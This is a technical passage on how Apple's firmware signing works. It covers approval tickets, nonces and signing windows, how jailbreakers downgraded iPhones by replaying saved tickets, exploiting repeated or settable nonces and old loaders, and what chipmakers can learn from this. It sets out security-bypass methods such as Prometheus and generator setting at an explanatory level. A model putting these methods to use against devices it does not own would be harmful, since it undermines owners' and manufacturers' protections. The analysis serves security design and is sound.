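Before the 3GS appeared, Apple had argued the opposite in a filing against a proposed legal exemption for jailbreaking. The filing, quoted in LWN's *Apple: why iPhone jailbreaking should not be allowed* (2009), said the exemption would destroy a "chain of trust" that protected users from malfunctions caused by unauthorized modifications. That argument defends protecting owners from their own choices. Apple's *iOS Security* (2012) makes a stronger argument, based on the risk that a thief would downgrade the device, and adds that the nonce prevents an attacker from using a saved server response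 to do so.

The people known to have saved responses were mostly owners and the developers who helped them, but saved responses could also put owners at risk. An attacker who had once read a phone's ECID could request a signature, keep it, and use it if they later got the phone. Saurik's archive may have increased the risk for its users. It looked up signatures by ECID, so a thief with a registered phone could in principle have used the owner's saved signatures.

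Apple could not have made iPhone OS 3.0 safe to approve by limiting approval to installations that erase the phone. Developers with test phones would have lost nothing under that limit, and it was supposed to leave a thief with an empty device. But the flaw was in iBSS, a loader that runs before the restore erases anything, so a thief with an approved copy could take control of the phone and skip the erasure. Apple could safely have approved old versions on this condition only if their loaders had no known flaw, and those versions were of little use to jailbreakers.

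## How a nonce limits each authorization to one installation

In iOS 5, released in 2011, Apple added a nonce to each approval ticket to prevent owners from reusing saved ones. Each of the phone's bootloaders generates a new nonce whenever it starts, so a previously saved ticket no longer matches.

The phone verifies Apple's signature on the ticket, then checks that the nonce in the ticket matches the number the phone has just generated. The owner can still supply any genuine ticket that Apple ever issued for the phone, but the phone will reject earlier tickets because their nonces don't match. This works as long as the owner cannot influence the new number and the phone never skips the comparison.

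Apple had already used a nonce for the iPhone 4's modem. According to The iPhone Wiki's *Nonce*, that modem accepted only firmware that Apple was still signing. iH8sn0w pointed out the resemblance in 2012 and concluded that, because of the nonce, owners could no longer replay saved answers from saurik's server or from a program on their own computers.

Matching a nonce by luck is hopeless if the phone generates it properly. An iPhone 5 ticket that axi0mX (2017), in *apticket-nonce-checker*, uses as an example has a nonce of 20 bytes, or 160 bits, which allows about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ values. With k saved tickets and m restarts, the chance of a match is at most km/2¹⁶⁰. Someone who had a million tickets for one phone and restarted it every minute for ten years would have a chance of about 4 in 10³⁶. (iH8sn0w's slides gave even longer odds, but he had counted 72 hexadecimal digits where axi0mX's ticket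 has 40.)

Jailbreakers therefore left the odds alone and looked for cases where the phone skipped the comparison or repeated a number.

### Restores that did not ask for a fresh nonce

Owners of an iPhone 4S, iPad 2 or third-generation iPad running iOS 5 could still use saved tickets to move to another version of iOS 5. Saurik, who knew of the method secondhand, believed that the device failed to reset its nonce at some point. If the nonce never changes, a ticket saved for it keeps working, much as signatures did when they covered only the ECID.

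iH8sn0w, who found the gap independently of the iPhone Dev Team, gave a more specific explanation. In recovery mode, the device would accept iBEC, the second loader in a restore, if its version was the same as or newer than that of the ticket stored on the device. It did not require a new ticket with a fresh nonce. In effect, recovery mode relied on a version ratchet, and the owner could turn the ratchet back by replacing the stored ticket.

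To go from 5.1.1 to 5.0.1, the owner needed the saved 5.0.1 ticket and the saved signature for that version's first loader:

1. The owner started a restore of 5.1.1, the version already on the device, so the opening checks succeeded.
2. The restore then wrote the 5.0.1 ticket, first loader and iBoot to storage in place of the 5.1.1 ones. The ticket got in because it used the same kind of container as a boot image, and the restore software wrote whatever images the firmware package listed.
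3. The device restarted into the 5.0.1 iBoot. An ordinary start requires no fresh nonce, and the three old items matched one another.
4. Recovery mode compared the 5.0.1 iBEC with the stored ticket, which was now also from 5.0.1, and accepted it. A full restore of 5.0.1 could begin.

Apple closed the gap in iOS 6 at the second step. It made any restore without a ticket fail. It also had the restore software check the type of every image before writing it, so that nobody could pass off a ticket as a boot image. Devices still on iOS 5 continued to have the gap. By 2013, saurik had found that on recent devices with iOS 6, a saved ticket could not even be used to reinstall the version already running.

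A safer design would compare the nonce wherever the device accepts a loader from outside. It would also let only the code that made this comparison replace the stored ticket.

### The iPad 2's detour through iOS 4

Apple added the nonce check in the iOS 5 bootloaders, but the boot ROM in devices it had already sold could not perform it. On the iPad 2, the boot ROM checked the first loader by its per-file signature, which had no nonce. An owner who had saved that signature for iOS 4.3 could use it indefinitely.

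The owner put the iPad into DFU mode, in which the boot ROM takes its first loader over the cable, and sent it the 4.3 version of iBSS. The boot ROM accepted the signature. Because this loader predated the nonce, it started an iBEC from iOS 5 without requiring a fresh ticket, and the iPad could then be restored with saved iOS 5 approvals. According to saurik, this worked even on an iPad that had already been updated to iOS 6. Models with a cellular modem were harder to downgrade because the modem firmware still needed a current signature, according to The iPhone Wiki.

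The detour through iOS 4 was useful only on the iPad 2. Earlier devices had a boot ROM flaw that made the detour unnecessary, and later ones had never run iOS 4, so nobody had iOS 4 signatures for them.

Apple could not fix the iPad 2's boot ROM. A hardware version ratchet might have blocked the old loaders, if the chip had one and Apple had been willing to raise it. The A7 processor ended the problem for new devices because its boot ROM checks tickets itself. A chipmaker that adds a nonce in a later update has the same problem because every approval it issued without a nonce remains usable for as long as the boot ROM accepts that kind of approval. To prevent this, the nonce check has to be in the boot ROM of the first chip sold.

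### The iOS 6 tickets that could not start a phone

After the repairs in iOS 6, saved iOS 6 tickets were useful only on the iPhone 3GS, the iPhone 4 and the fourth-generation iPod touch. The boot ROM flaw in these devices let their owners bypass the nonce comparison during a restore. The device still needed a ticket with the right hashes each time it started, but an old one worked. These devices belonged to 25.8 percent of Cydia's users.

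Those were the users affected by the incomplete tickets Cydia had saved for iOS 6.0 to 6.1.2. The tickets were incomplete because Cydia's requests had included only files with a partial digest in the build manifest, and some boot components lacked one.

Saurik explained that this fault went undetected because the developers whose programs used tickets had also written programs to download them, and they tested with their own downloads, which were complete. He had never used a ticket himself. Users who ran into the fault tended to assume they had made a mistake because the rules about which ticket worked on which device had become so complicated.

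Few people had tried the tickets. While iOS 6.0 was current, it had no jailbreak that survived a restart, so most people with saved tickets wanted to go back to iOS 5. When such a jailbreak appeared for iOS 6, owners could restore the current version and use it. The missing tickets became a serious loss only when iOS 6.1.3 blocked that jailbreak.

Owners still running an affected version could use the boot ROM flaw to extract the complete ticket from their device and save that instead. Anyone who had already updated had no ticket to extract. MuscleNerd changed redsn0w so that a similar fault would be discovered while Apple was still signing the version, probably on the first day.

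Anyone who saves approvals for a legitimate purpose, such as reinstalling firmware on failed machines, should test one on real hardware before the signing window closes, because nobody can request a replacement afterward.

### Tickets that had no nonce

In 2017, a jailbreaker known as alitek123 devised another way around the comparison, this time on devices with 32-bit processors, such as the iPhone 4S and iPhone 5. In iOS 9, these devices compared the nonce only if the ticket contained one, so the restore continued if the ticket had none.

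Tickets without a nonce existed because Apple's server had signed requests that left it out. axi0mX wrote a small program that told owners which kind of ticket they had. His examples are two iPhone 5 tickets, one for iOS 8.3 with a nonce and one for iOS 9.3.5 without. He warned that a ticket extracted from a phone would probably have a nonce and therefore be useless. The useful tickets were those that a ticket-saving program had requested from Apple without restoring the phone.

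The first public tool to use the flaw, iDeviceReRestore, appeared on April 2, 2017, and did not need a jailbreak. By then, these devices had gone more than 17 months without a jailbreak for any version Apple was signing.

A later version of iOS could not fully fix the mistake, because the faulty check was in the iOS 9 loader and the owner could still run that loader. If the phone ran another version, the owner entered DFU mode and sent the iOS 9 iBSS with its saved per-file signature, much as on the iPad 2. The faulty loader then accepted the ticket without a nonce.

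The server could have prevented this by refusing any request without a nonce, or the phone could have prevented it by rejecting a missing nonce as it would a wrong one. The later Image4 format gives Apple a general way to make the phone reject a missing nonce, because its certificate rules can require a property to be present.

### Nonces that came up again

In December 2016, the developer tihmstar presented a technique called Prometheus at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. The abstract of his talk, *Downgrading iOS: From past to present*, describes it as the first way to downgrade 64-bit devices. It was also the first method since Apple introduced tickets that could work without a jailbreak or a flaw in the boot code.

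The method worked because some phones generated the same nonces repeatedly. In The iPhone Wiki's *Prometheus*, tihmstar describes collecting nonces from his own iPhone 5s and finding the most common one. While Apple was still signing iOS 10.1.1, he requested a ticket for that version with that nonce. After the signing window closed, he could restart the phone until it generated the same nonce again, and the ticket was then valid.

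If a phone generates only 300 different nonces, all equally likely, a saved ticket has a 1 in 300 chance of matching the nonce at each restart. The chance of at least one match in m restarts is 1 − (299/300)^m, which passes one half at 208 restarts.

| Nonces the phone generates | Saved tickets | Chance of a match per restart | Restarts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁶⁰, equally likely | 1 | 1 in 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ | About 10⁴⁸ |
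| 300, equally likely | 1 | 1 in 300 | 208 |
| 300, equally likely | 5, each with a different nonce | 1 in 60 | 42 |
| Any number, with one nonce in 5% of starts | 1, for that nonce | 1 in 20 | 14 |

At one restart a minute, 208 restarts take about three and a half hours, and five tickets reduce this to 42 minutes.

The last row matters most to a designer. Apple's server signs whatever nonce a request contains, so an owner can find the phone's most common nonce, then request a ticket for it. The protection depends on how often that nonce occurs. A phone that can generate trillions of nonces but produces one particular nonce in 5% of starts is easier to attack than a phone with 300 equally likely nonces.

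The repeats occurred in two places. *futurerestore* (tihmstar, 2016) reports that in recovery mode they affected phones and tablets with an A7 processor on iOS 9.1 to 10.2 and the first beta of 10.3. The common values changed between iOS 9 and iOS 10, so the tickets some owners had saved for the iOS 9 values were useless after the update. Apple apparently fixed the recovery-mode fault in iOS 10.2.1, since the wiki excludes that version from those affected.

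According to *tsschecker*, devices with A7 and A8 processors repeated nonces in DFU mode regardless of iOS version. tihmstar thought this probably applied only to units from after about September 2015. Because the fault does not depend on the iOS version, it is probably in the boot ROM, where Apple could not correct it.

It is unclear why the random numbers were so poor. A chip can take its nonces from a hardware source such as the one in Apple's Secure Enclave, which combines several ring oscillators, circuits whose timing varies unpredictably. The fault is also easy to test for. If a phone has only 300 equally likely nonces, 50 restarts have about a 99 percent chance of producing at least one repeat. A less extreme fault takes longer to find. With a million equally likely nonces, a tester would need about 1,200 restarts for an even chance of seeing a repeat. A manufacturer would have to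 run the test separately in each startup mode, because a phone may generate good nonces in one and poor ones in another.

On current devices, The iPhone Wiki puts the chance of a repeat at "practically zero".

### A stored seed that the owner could set

The other form of Prometheus needed no waiting. Since the A7 chip, the phone has computed its nonce by hashing a stored seed, which jailbreakers call the generator. The phone keeps the generator in NVRAM, a small memory that retains settings when the power is off, and creates one at random if none is stored.

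The phone probably stores a value because an update that begins while the system is running gets its ticket before the restart, and the nonce must still be available when the bootloader checks it.

According to a guide by m1stadev, the nonce has 160 bits on devices with A7 to A9 processors and 256 bits from the A10 on, but the generator it is hashed from has only 64. Hashing cannot create new possibilities, so the phone can produce at most 2⁶⁴ nonces, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, however long they are. The attacker with a million tickets and ten years of restarts would therefore have a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. That is still small, and Apple would first have to sign a million tickets for one phone, but a longer generator would have added almost no overhead.

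The more serious problem was that the owner of a jailbroken phone could choose the generator it stored. On processors up to the A11, the nonce was n = H(g), where g is the generator and H is a public hash function. An owner could choose g, calculate n on any computer, and request a ticket for n while Apple was still signing the firmware version. Months later, the owner could write g to the phone, which would then generate n and accept the old ticket.

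Jailbreaking programs had standard generators. The default in one called unc0ver was sixteen ones. The same generator gave the same nonce on every phone that used the same hash. Anyone who knew a phone's ECID could therefore save usable tickets for it without access to the phone, although the nonce had been meant to end this kind of collection.

Setting the generator required a flaw in the iOS version the phone was running, because Apple protected the setting and tihmstar's method first had to patch the kernel. The flaw did not have to allow a full jailbreak. The iPhone Wiki's *PhœnixNonce* describes a program from August 2017 that originally only set the generator on 64-bit devices running iOS 9.3.4 and 9.3.5. An owner with a saved ticket could use a limited flaw of this kind to move to a version with a more useful flaw.

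iDownloadBlog's *Guide to futurerestore* gives an example that involves moving forward. A phone runs iOS 13.5, and Apple signs only 14.5. The owner wants 14.3, because there is a jailbreak for it. Apple's tools offer only 14.5, but with a saved ticket and control of the generator, the owner can install 14.3. A version ratchet would not have stopped this, since 14.3 is newer than 13.5.

### Mixing a chip secret into the nonce

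Starting with the A12 processor, Apple made the nonce depend on the chip as well as the generator. Each chip contains a secret encryption key, the UID. The chip encrypts a fixed value c with this key to get a second key, K = Enc(UID, c). It then encrypts the generator g with K and hashes the result to get the nonce, n = H(Enc(K, g)). Jailbreakers call this nonce entangling.

The same generator now gives a different nonce on every device, and nobody can calculate it without the chip, so a collector who knows only the ECID can no longer tell which nonce to request. An owner who has the device can still find out, because the same generator always gives the same nonce on that device. m1stadev explains that owners need to read the generator and its nonce only once and can then use the pair for every ticket they save. A program called blobsaver can read the pair even from a phone without a jailbreak,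 by restarting the phone into recovery mode several times.

Chip-bound nonces prevent strangers from collecting tickets for a device, but they do little to stop an owner who reads the necessary values from the chip in advance. The owner of many AI chips with the same design could do this for all of them. To use a saved ticket, though, the owner must still restore the old generator, which requires exploiting a flaw in the running system.

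Apple describes the attacker it had in mind in source code for a related set of nonces, which cover disk images and other separately approved parts of the system. This attacker has an old manifest that has since become invalid, knows the raw nonce value that went with it, and can run ordinary programs on the device. The design defeats this attacker as follows:

1. Only the kernel can write the stored seed.
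2. To request an approval, the kernel encrypts the seed with a key derived from the chip's secret and hashes the result.
3. At startup, the system copies the seed into memory that the hardware then protects against changes. It uses this copy to check manifests.
4. To retire an approval, the system sets a flag that only the kernel can write. The next startup generates a new seed, and the old manifest no longer matches.

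An ordinary program that learns an old seed cannot restore it. Apple's list does not include an attacker who controls the kernel, and the people who set generators on jailbroken phones had that control. If the owner may be the adversary, the seed must be inaccessible to any software the owner might take over, including the operating system.

The same source code shows that a nonce can limit how long an approval lasts. The system generates a new nonce for disk images at every boot, so an approval for a disk image expires at the next boot. The approval for iOS itself has to remain valid across boots.

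### Separate nonces for other components

The main processor's ticket does not cover everything in a phone. The Secure Enclave and the modem have their own nonces, which are unaffected by setting the main processor's generator. According to Cryptiiiic, a developer of downgrading methods, no setting lets an owner hold the Secure Enclave's nonce constant. Prometheus got around this by combining an old main system with Secure Enclave and modem firmware that Apple was still signing, each with a fresh ticket.

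That combination starts only if the old and new parts are compatible. The Secure Enclave firmware from iOS 10 did not work with iOS 9, so owners could move between versions of iOS 10 but not return to iOS 9. iDownloadBlog's guide says the firmware usually works with a few iOS versions on either side. For example, the firmware from iOS 14.5 worked with 14.3 and 14.4 but not with 12.4. Each new Secure Enclave release could therefore make some saved tickets useless, whether or not Apple intended it.

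iOS 16 added a component called Cryptex1, which holds nearly all the system's shared libraries, the code that most programs depend on. Apple introduced it so that it could send out small security fixes faster than full updates. Cryptex1 is software, but the phone treats it like a separate processor, with its own ticket and its own nonce. The phone generates that nonce from a seed, and when Cryptiiiic wrote about it in early 2023, nobody knew how to preserve the seed across restarts.

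Owners therefore had to combine an old version of iOS with the current Cryptex1, whose libraries rarely work with a system from a different release. Cryptiiiic reported that with the Cryptex1 from 16.3.1, versions 16.0 to 16.1.2 would not start, and version 16.2 started but froze on the setup screen where the user chooses a country. Cryptiiiic concluded that downgrading had become impossible on the A12 and later processors, except between closely related versions such as 16.3.1 and 16.3.

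| Device and version to install | What the owner needs besides saved approvals |
|---|---|
| iPhone 3GS, iOS 3 or 4 | Nothing more for the main system |
| iPad 2, iOS 5 | A device still on iOS 5, or saved signatures for iOS 4.3 |
| A7 to A11, up to iOS 15 | A repeated nonce or control of the generator, and compatible Secure Enclave and modem firmware that Apple still signs |
| A12 or later, up to iOS 15 | Control of the generator, a ticket for the nonce it gives on that device, and the same compatible firmware |
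| A12 or later, iOS 16 onward | Everything in the previous row, and a compatible Cryptex1 that Apple still signs |

Apple made old tickets much less useful by requiring fresh approval for several components that have to work together. A chipmaker could do the same with the separate processors on an accelerator board, provided that they depend on one another. If an old version of the main system works with new firmware in every other component, those components' nonces will not prevent someone from installing it.

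Cryptiiiic's conclusion did not apply to devices with a known boot ROM flaw, which at the time meant those with an A11 or earlier chip. Paganini (2026) reported in *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* that researchers published such a flaw for the A12 and A13 in June 2026.

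## Running the signing server and closing a signing window

When the nonce check works, each approval is valid for only one installation, so Apple can control which versions people install by changing the list of permitted versions on its server. Apple closes a version's signing window by removing that version from the list. It doesn't have to send anything to the phones, change the firmware files or retire a key.

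### What closing a window does

Once Apple closes the signing window for an iOS version, every new installation of that version fails, including a reinstallation on a phone that already had it. Phones already running the version keep working, since they start up without contacting Apple. When Apple stopped signing iOS 26.6.2 in September 2026, the Italian news site iPhoneItalia told readers still on iOS 26 that they did not have to move to iOS 27.

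Apple therefore cannot use the signing server to force an update. In October 2026, researchers from the security company Calif jailbroke an iPhone 18 Pro running iOS 27.0.1, and a week later they jailbroke a newly launched model running 27.1. According to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026), iOS 27.2 fixed most of the flaws they used. Apple can close the signing window for 27.1 to stop updated phones from returning to a version with those flaws, but this does not affect owners who stay on 27.1 hoping that someone will publish a jailbreak for it.

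Apple also still has to fix old systems even though it closes signing windows. iTnews reported on a flaw in CoreGraphics, the part of the system that draws images and documents, which affected every release before iOS 27. Apple said that attackers might already have used it against specific people. It fixed the flaw for iOS 26 on September 28, but owners of the iPhone XS, XS Max and XR, which cannot run anything newer than iOS 18, had to wait another four weeks for a fix.

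During those four weeks, every version that Apple could approve for these three models had the flaw. If the server had strictly refused to approve versions with known flaws, nobody could have restored these devices. The server therefore has to approve the safest version available for each model, even if that version has a known flaw.

The list of permitted versions therefore differs by model. When Apple released iOS 27.2.1 in November, it also released 26.7.3 and 18.7.12 for people on older systems (The Geek, *Вышла iOS 27.2.1*).

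### How long Apple waits

If a manufacturer closes the old version's signing window on the day it releases a new version, nobody can downgrade an updated device to exploit the flaws just fixed. But owners also cannot return to the old version if the new one is faulty. Keeping the window open longer gives owners more time to discover a fault and go back, but also gives attackers more time to downgrade devices.

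Old flaws become more dangerous once a fix is out, because the release notes describe them and attackers can compare the old and new files. 9to5Mac's *Apple stops signing iOS 26.1, here's what that means* gives the example of iOS 26.2, which fixed two flaws that attackers could exploit before Apple had a fix. Once those flaws were public, phones still running 26.1 became more attractive targets.

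Apple's description of the update process contains no timetable for ending the signing of older versions. heise online's *Discontinued* says that Apple usually waits a week after a new release before it stops signing the old one, and reports from the past year are consistent with this.

MacRumors' *You Can No Longer Downgrade to iOS 26.1* (2025) reported that Apple stopped signing iOS 26.1 a week after 26.2 came out. Apple next stopped signing iOS 26.2, after releasing iOS 26.2.1 with support for a new model of its AirTag tracker, according to MacRumors' *Apple Stops Signing iOS 26.2, Blocking Downgrades From iOS 26.2.1* (2026). The table also draws on MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 No Longer Signed by Apple, Blocking Downgrades From iOS 26.4.1* (2026), Hall's *Apple stops signing iOS 26.5.1 after critical security fix release* (2026), and MacRumors' *You Can No Longer Downgrade From iOS 27 to iOS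 26* (2026).

| Version closed | Newer version | Date of closing | Wait after the newer version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 26.1 | iOS 26.2 | Reported December 19, 2025 | About a week | MacRumors |
| iOS 26.2 | iOS 26.2.1 | February 2, 2026 | About a week | MacRumors |
| iOS 26.4 | iOS 26.4.1 | April 15, 2026 | A week | MacRumors |
| iOS 26.5 and 26.5.1 | iOS 26.5.2, June 29 | By July 7, 2026 | Eight days at most | Hall |
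| iOS 26.6.2 | iOS 27, September 14 | September 21, 2026 | A week | MacRumors |

If Apple kept to this habit after iOS 27.2 came out on October 26, it closed the window for 27.1 in early November.

The wait hardly varied with the urgency of the fixes. Hall reported that Apple moved some security fixes planned for iOS 26.6 forward into 26.5.2, citing the risk of hacking with AI tools. Apple still kept signing 26.5.1 for about the usual week after releasing 26.5.2.

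Apple has done this since at least 2018, when it stopped signing iOS 11.2, 11.2.1 and 11.2.2 eight days after releasing 11.2.5 on January 23, according to MacRumors' *Apple Stops Signing Older Versions of iOS 11* (2018). It has sometimes waited longer. MacRumors' *Apple Stops Signing iOS 17.2, Downgrading No Longer Possible* (2024) reported that Apple stopped signing iOS 17.2 about two weeks after releasing 17.2.1.

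Apple no longer shows the old version on the phone, so an owner who wants to go back during that week has to download the firmware package to a computer and install it over a cable. According to heise online, the owner can then restore data only from a backup made before the update.

Apple also doesn't announce the closing date, so owners don't know how long they have. When Apple closed iOS 18.6.2 in September 2025, a reader of MacRumors' *Apple Stops Signing iOS 18.6.2, iOS 26 Downgrades Now Impossible* had just downloaded the package and found that the restore would have worked two hours earlier. Apple publishes a list of current releases that companies' device-management software can query. A chipmaker whose customers run data centers would probably have to announce closing dates as well. If its nonces work, advance notice does little to help customers evade the deadline, because they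 cannot store approvals to use later.

A week may also be too short a wait for a chipmaker. Suppose a new version has a fault that appears on one device in 100,000 each day. If 200 million phones run that version, the fault appears about 2,000 times a day, and the phone maker will hear of it within hours. If 10,000 accelerators run it, the fault appears once every ten days on average, so the chipmaker has only an even chance of seeing any cases within a week. For a 95 percent chance, it would have to wait about 30 days. The chipmaker would do better to base the wait on the total running time of updated devices than on a fixed number of days.

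A manufacturer can reopen a signing window it closed too early, which helps when a fault affects many customers. But if the update breaks only one company's software, the manufacturer is unlikely to reopen the window for everyone. That company depends on the initial wait before the window closes, which is long enough only if the company tests new versions promptly.

### Why iOS 26.7 offered no way back

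On September 14, 2026, Apple released iOS 27, along with iOS 26.7 for people who wanted to stay on the older system. A week later it stopped signing 26.6.2 but kept signing 26.7. An owner who disliked iOS 27 might reasonably have expected to be able to go back to 26.7.

That was impossible because Apple offered 26.7 only as an update for phones already running iOS 26. According to Letem světem Applem's *Z iOS 27 už se nedá vrátit zpět na iOS 26* (2026), Apple supplied no restore file, the complete firmware package that a computer needs to replace the system on a phone. The wireless update files can't be used instead because they contain only the components needed for that update.

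For the first week, owners could get around this by restoring 26.6.2, which had a restore file, and then updating wirelessly to 26.7. After September 21, the server refused the 26.6.2 restore.

Apple had done the same a year earlier with iOS 18.7, which it released alongside iOS 26. It stopped signing iOS 18.6.2 a week later. 9to5Mac's *Apple stops signing iOS 18.6.2, blocking iOS 26 downgrades* noted that Apple was still signing 18.7 but supplied no restore file for phones that could run iOS 26. A reader of MacRumors' *Apple Stops Signing iOS 18.6.2, iOS 26 Downgrades Now Impossible* (2025) explained the lost two-step route to others who did not understand why they could not install a version that Apple still signed.

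The missing file also affects people who never installed iOS 27. If a phone running iOS 26.7 needs a full restore, the owner cannot reinstall 26.7 and will end up on iOS 27.

Security explains why Apple closed 26.6.2. Letem světem Applem counted more than 80 flaws that Apple fixed in 26.7, including some in the kernel and one that let an attacker run code over Bluetooth. Security doesn't as easily explain why Apple withheld a restore file for 26.7 itself, since Apple recommended that version to people staying on iOS 26 and continued to fix it. (iOS 27 fixed more than 100 flaws, but some of the additional fixes may be for features that iOS 26 doesn't have.) One MacRumors reader made this objection in 2025 and suspected that Apple feared losing users of its new system. Apple may also have wanted to avoid testing and supporting one more kind of installation, but there is no good evidence for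 either motive.

A signing service's list of permitted versions is therefore not enough to show what owners can install, because the manufacturer also decides which packages to distribute and which starting versions they work from. A promise to keep approving an old version is of little use unless it also covers the files for a full restore.

### Withdrawing a faulty release

A manufacturer can also use the server to withdraw its newest version. In September 2014, Apple released iOS 8.0.1 and withdrew it the same day because it cut off cellular service and disabled the fingerprint reader on the iPhone 6 and 6 Plus. Apple told affected owners to reinstall iOS 8.0 from a computer, which worked only because its server was still approving 8.0. Apple released 8.0.2 the next day.

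On Monday, January 26, 2026, Apple released iOS 12.5.8, 15.8.6, 16.7.13 and 18.7.4 for older phones. It stopped signing all four that Wednesday, according to MacRumors' *Apple Stops Signing Newly Released iOS Updates for Older iPhones* (2026). Some phones still offered the updates, but their owners could no longer install them. Apple evidently runs the update catalog separately from the signing list and had changed only the list.

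Apple gave no reason. The likely cause was a fault that kept some older devices off the network of the Australian telephone company Telstra and prevented emergency calls. Telstra was investigating the fault with Apple and advised owners to delay the update. Later on Wednesday, Apple resumed signing three of the versions but not 16.7.13, and MacRumors concluded that only this version had the fault. A reader identified the affected phones as the iPhone 8, 8 Plus and X.

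Closing the window stopped more phones from getting the fault but did not repair those that had it. Their owners needed either a corrected version or a way to return to an earlier one. One iPhone X owner went back to 16.7.12, which Apple was still signing, then found that the phone had made a backup under 16.7.13 the night before. The backup required 16.7.13 or later, which the server no longer signed, so the owner had a working phone but could not restore the data.

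The withdrawal also showed that a manufacturer cannot always leave an update closed. Apple issued two of these releases mainly to replace a security certificate that expires in January 2027. Without the replacement, iMessage, FaceTime and Apple account sign-in would stop working on those phones.

When a manufacturer withdraws a release, it should keep signing the previous version, remove the faulty version from the catalog at the same time, and provide for data that already depends on the faulty version. If it had closed the previous version's signing window on release day, it would have to reopen that window quickly while customers waited.

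### Mistakes in the list of permitted versions

On July 8, 2026, Apple stopped signing several iOS versions for the iPhone 5c and for some cellular models of the iPad 2 and the first iPad mini. These included iOS 10.3.3 and 10.3.4 for the iPhone 5c, and iOS 9.3.5 and 9.3.6 for the two iPads. *Apple stops signing iOS versions for several older iPhones and iPads* (Mendes, 2026) reproduces the list posted by Aaron Perris, who tracks Apple's releases.

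Most of these were the newest versions the devices could run, so their owners could not install a newer one instead, as they usually can. Anyone who needed to restore an iPhone 5c that day could not complete the restore.

By the afternoon of July 9, Apple was signing the versions again. Mendes reported the change without giving a cause, so Apple may have made a mistake, or it may have intended to retire the devices and changed its mind. The quick reversal makes a mistake more likely.

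Apple apparently made two signing mistakes in January 2018. MacRumors' *Apple Accidentally Allowed Downgrades All the Way Back to iOS 6* (2018) reported that late on January 10, Apple stopped signing every iOS version for some old devices, including the iPhone 4s. When it restored those approvals, it also began signing versions it had stopped signing long before, some over five years old.

Reports differ on which versions Apple started signing again. iClarified's *Apple is Currently Signing Various iOS 6 to iOS 10 Firmware Versions* (2018) listed ten, from iOS 6.1.3 to 10.3.3, and said the oldest available version of iOS 11 was 11.2. MacRumors gave a range up to 11.1.2. The difference mattered to jailbreakers, who had a jailbreak for 11.1.2 but not for 11.2.

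The window stayed open for only a few hours, according to a report quoted in *Running Old iOS Versions* (2018), a blog post that collected reactions. Apple had not commented when MacRumors published its account. MacRumors inferred that someone had made an error while turning the approvals back on, and Mayo, in *Apple servers currently signing older iOS updates*, also thought the change was accidental.

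Many owners tried to downgrade while they could. MacRumors quoted a Reddit user who moved a parent's iPhone 5s and iPad mini 2 from iOS 11, which ran poorly on them, to iOS 7.1.1. The same user took an iPhone 7 back to iOS 10.3 to jailbreak it. Others wanted to avoid a feature Apple had recently added that slowed down phones with worn batteries. Mayo reported that most people trying to return to iOS 6 or 7 had trouble with activation, a separate step in which a phone registers with Apple after a restore. Activation therefore blocked some downgrades that the signing server had allowed.

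Apple could correct the list within hours but could not revoke the tickets it had already issued, so the downgraded phones could keep running the old systems indefinitely. Owners who could control their phone's nonce could also have saved tickets that morning to use later.

Wrongly closing a window does less lasting harm than wrongly opening one. If a window is closed by mistake, owners can restore their devices once the manufacturer corrects the list, although some may have been without a working device in the meantime. The manufacturer should therefore let one employee close a window in an emergency but require a second person's approval to reopen one.

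Simple automatic checks would catch many errors before they reached customers. The server software can reject any change that leaves a supported model with no permitted version, which would have prevented the closings of July 2026 and of January 10, 2018, if they were mistakes. Before each change takes effect, a test program can send one request for every combination of model and version and compare the answers with the intended list. For 50 models and 200 versions, this means 10,000 requests and takes a few minutes. If the chip has a version ratchet, it will also refuse any version below its counter, even if the server approves that version by mistake.

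Outside observers found the errors in both cases. Perris noticed the missing approvals in 2026, and the tracking website IPSW.me showed the changes in 2018. They could do this because anyone can query Apple's server to check whether it approves a version. A chipmaker that accepts requests only from its customers would lose these observers and have to watch its own list more carefully.

### When the server is unavailable

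An office with 500 iPhones can download a release once and keep it on a Mac, but Apple must still approve each installation.

If the server fails, working phones keep working. A phone that was about to update stays on its old version, and its owner can try again later. A phone with a damaged system cannot start until the server is back. The device must refuse the installation while it gets no answer. If it went ahead after repeated failed attempts, an owner could install any version by unplugging the network cable.

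Even a service that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. Most phone owners can tolerate that, but a data center operator who has taken thousands of machines out of use to install an urgent fix would lose a lot of money in nine hours. An attacker who wants machines to stay on a flawed version could also try to cause an outage by flooding the server with requests or cutting the network connection.

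Shutting the service down permanently would be worse. Devices would keep running, but each would become unusable the first time it needed a restore. Suppose a company owns 10,000 accelerators and 2 percent of them need a restore each year. Five years after the chipmaker closed its server, about 960 would be out of use despite having working hardware.

A manufacturer can prepare for this in several ways. It can promise to run the server for a fixed number of years, but customers then depend on the company surviving. It can give a copy of the server and its key to a trustee, but the key could then be stolen from the trustee too. Or it can publish a final version with a global signature, which any device of that model will accept without a server. The boot code must support global signatures from the start, and the manufacturer can never withdraw that final version, even if someone finds a flaw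 in it.

### The signing load of a large release

A signing server has to handle many requests at once, but each takes little work. For a rough estimate, suppose that a billion devices will install a release, that 20 percent do so on the first day, and that the busiest hour has three times the average traffic. Each device needs three tickets, for the main processor, the modem and Cryptex1.

On the first day, 200 million devices average about 2,300 installations a second (200,000,000 / 86,400). In the busiest hour, that rises to about 7,000 a second, which requires roughly 21,000 tickets a second. The other rows of the table use the same assumptions about peaks and tickets.

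| Rollout | Devices | Time | Average installations per second | Tickets per second at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone release, first day | 200 million | 1 day | 2,315 | 20,800 |
| Phone release, all devices evenly | 1 billion | 4 weeks | 413 | 3,700 |
| A chipmaker's whole fleet | 5 million | 1 day | 58 | 520 |
| One AI data center | 10,000 | 1 hour | 2.8 | 25 |

If one signing machine can make 1,000 signatures a second, the phone release needs 21 machines at its peak, and perhaps twice that to allow for failures. Without the one-signature ticket, each phone would need 17 signatures, as in 2009, and the main processors alone would require about 118,000 signatures a second.

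Delivering the firmware involves sending much more data than signing it does. If an update is one gigabyte and each exchange with the signing server is 10 kilobytes, the update is more than 30,000 times as large as the three exchanges together. A chipmaker with a few million accelerators could sign for all of them with one or two machines, and would need more only in case some failed.

The manufacturer can reduce the peak by offering the update to a portion of devices each day. This also lets it discover a serious fault in the update while most devices are still on the old version. But devices updated last remain vulnerable to the published flaws for longer.

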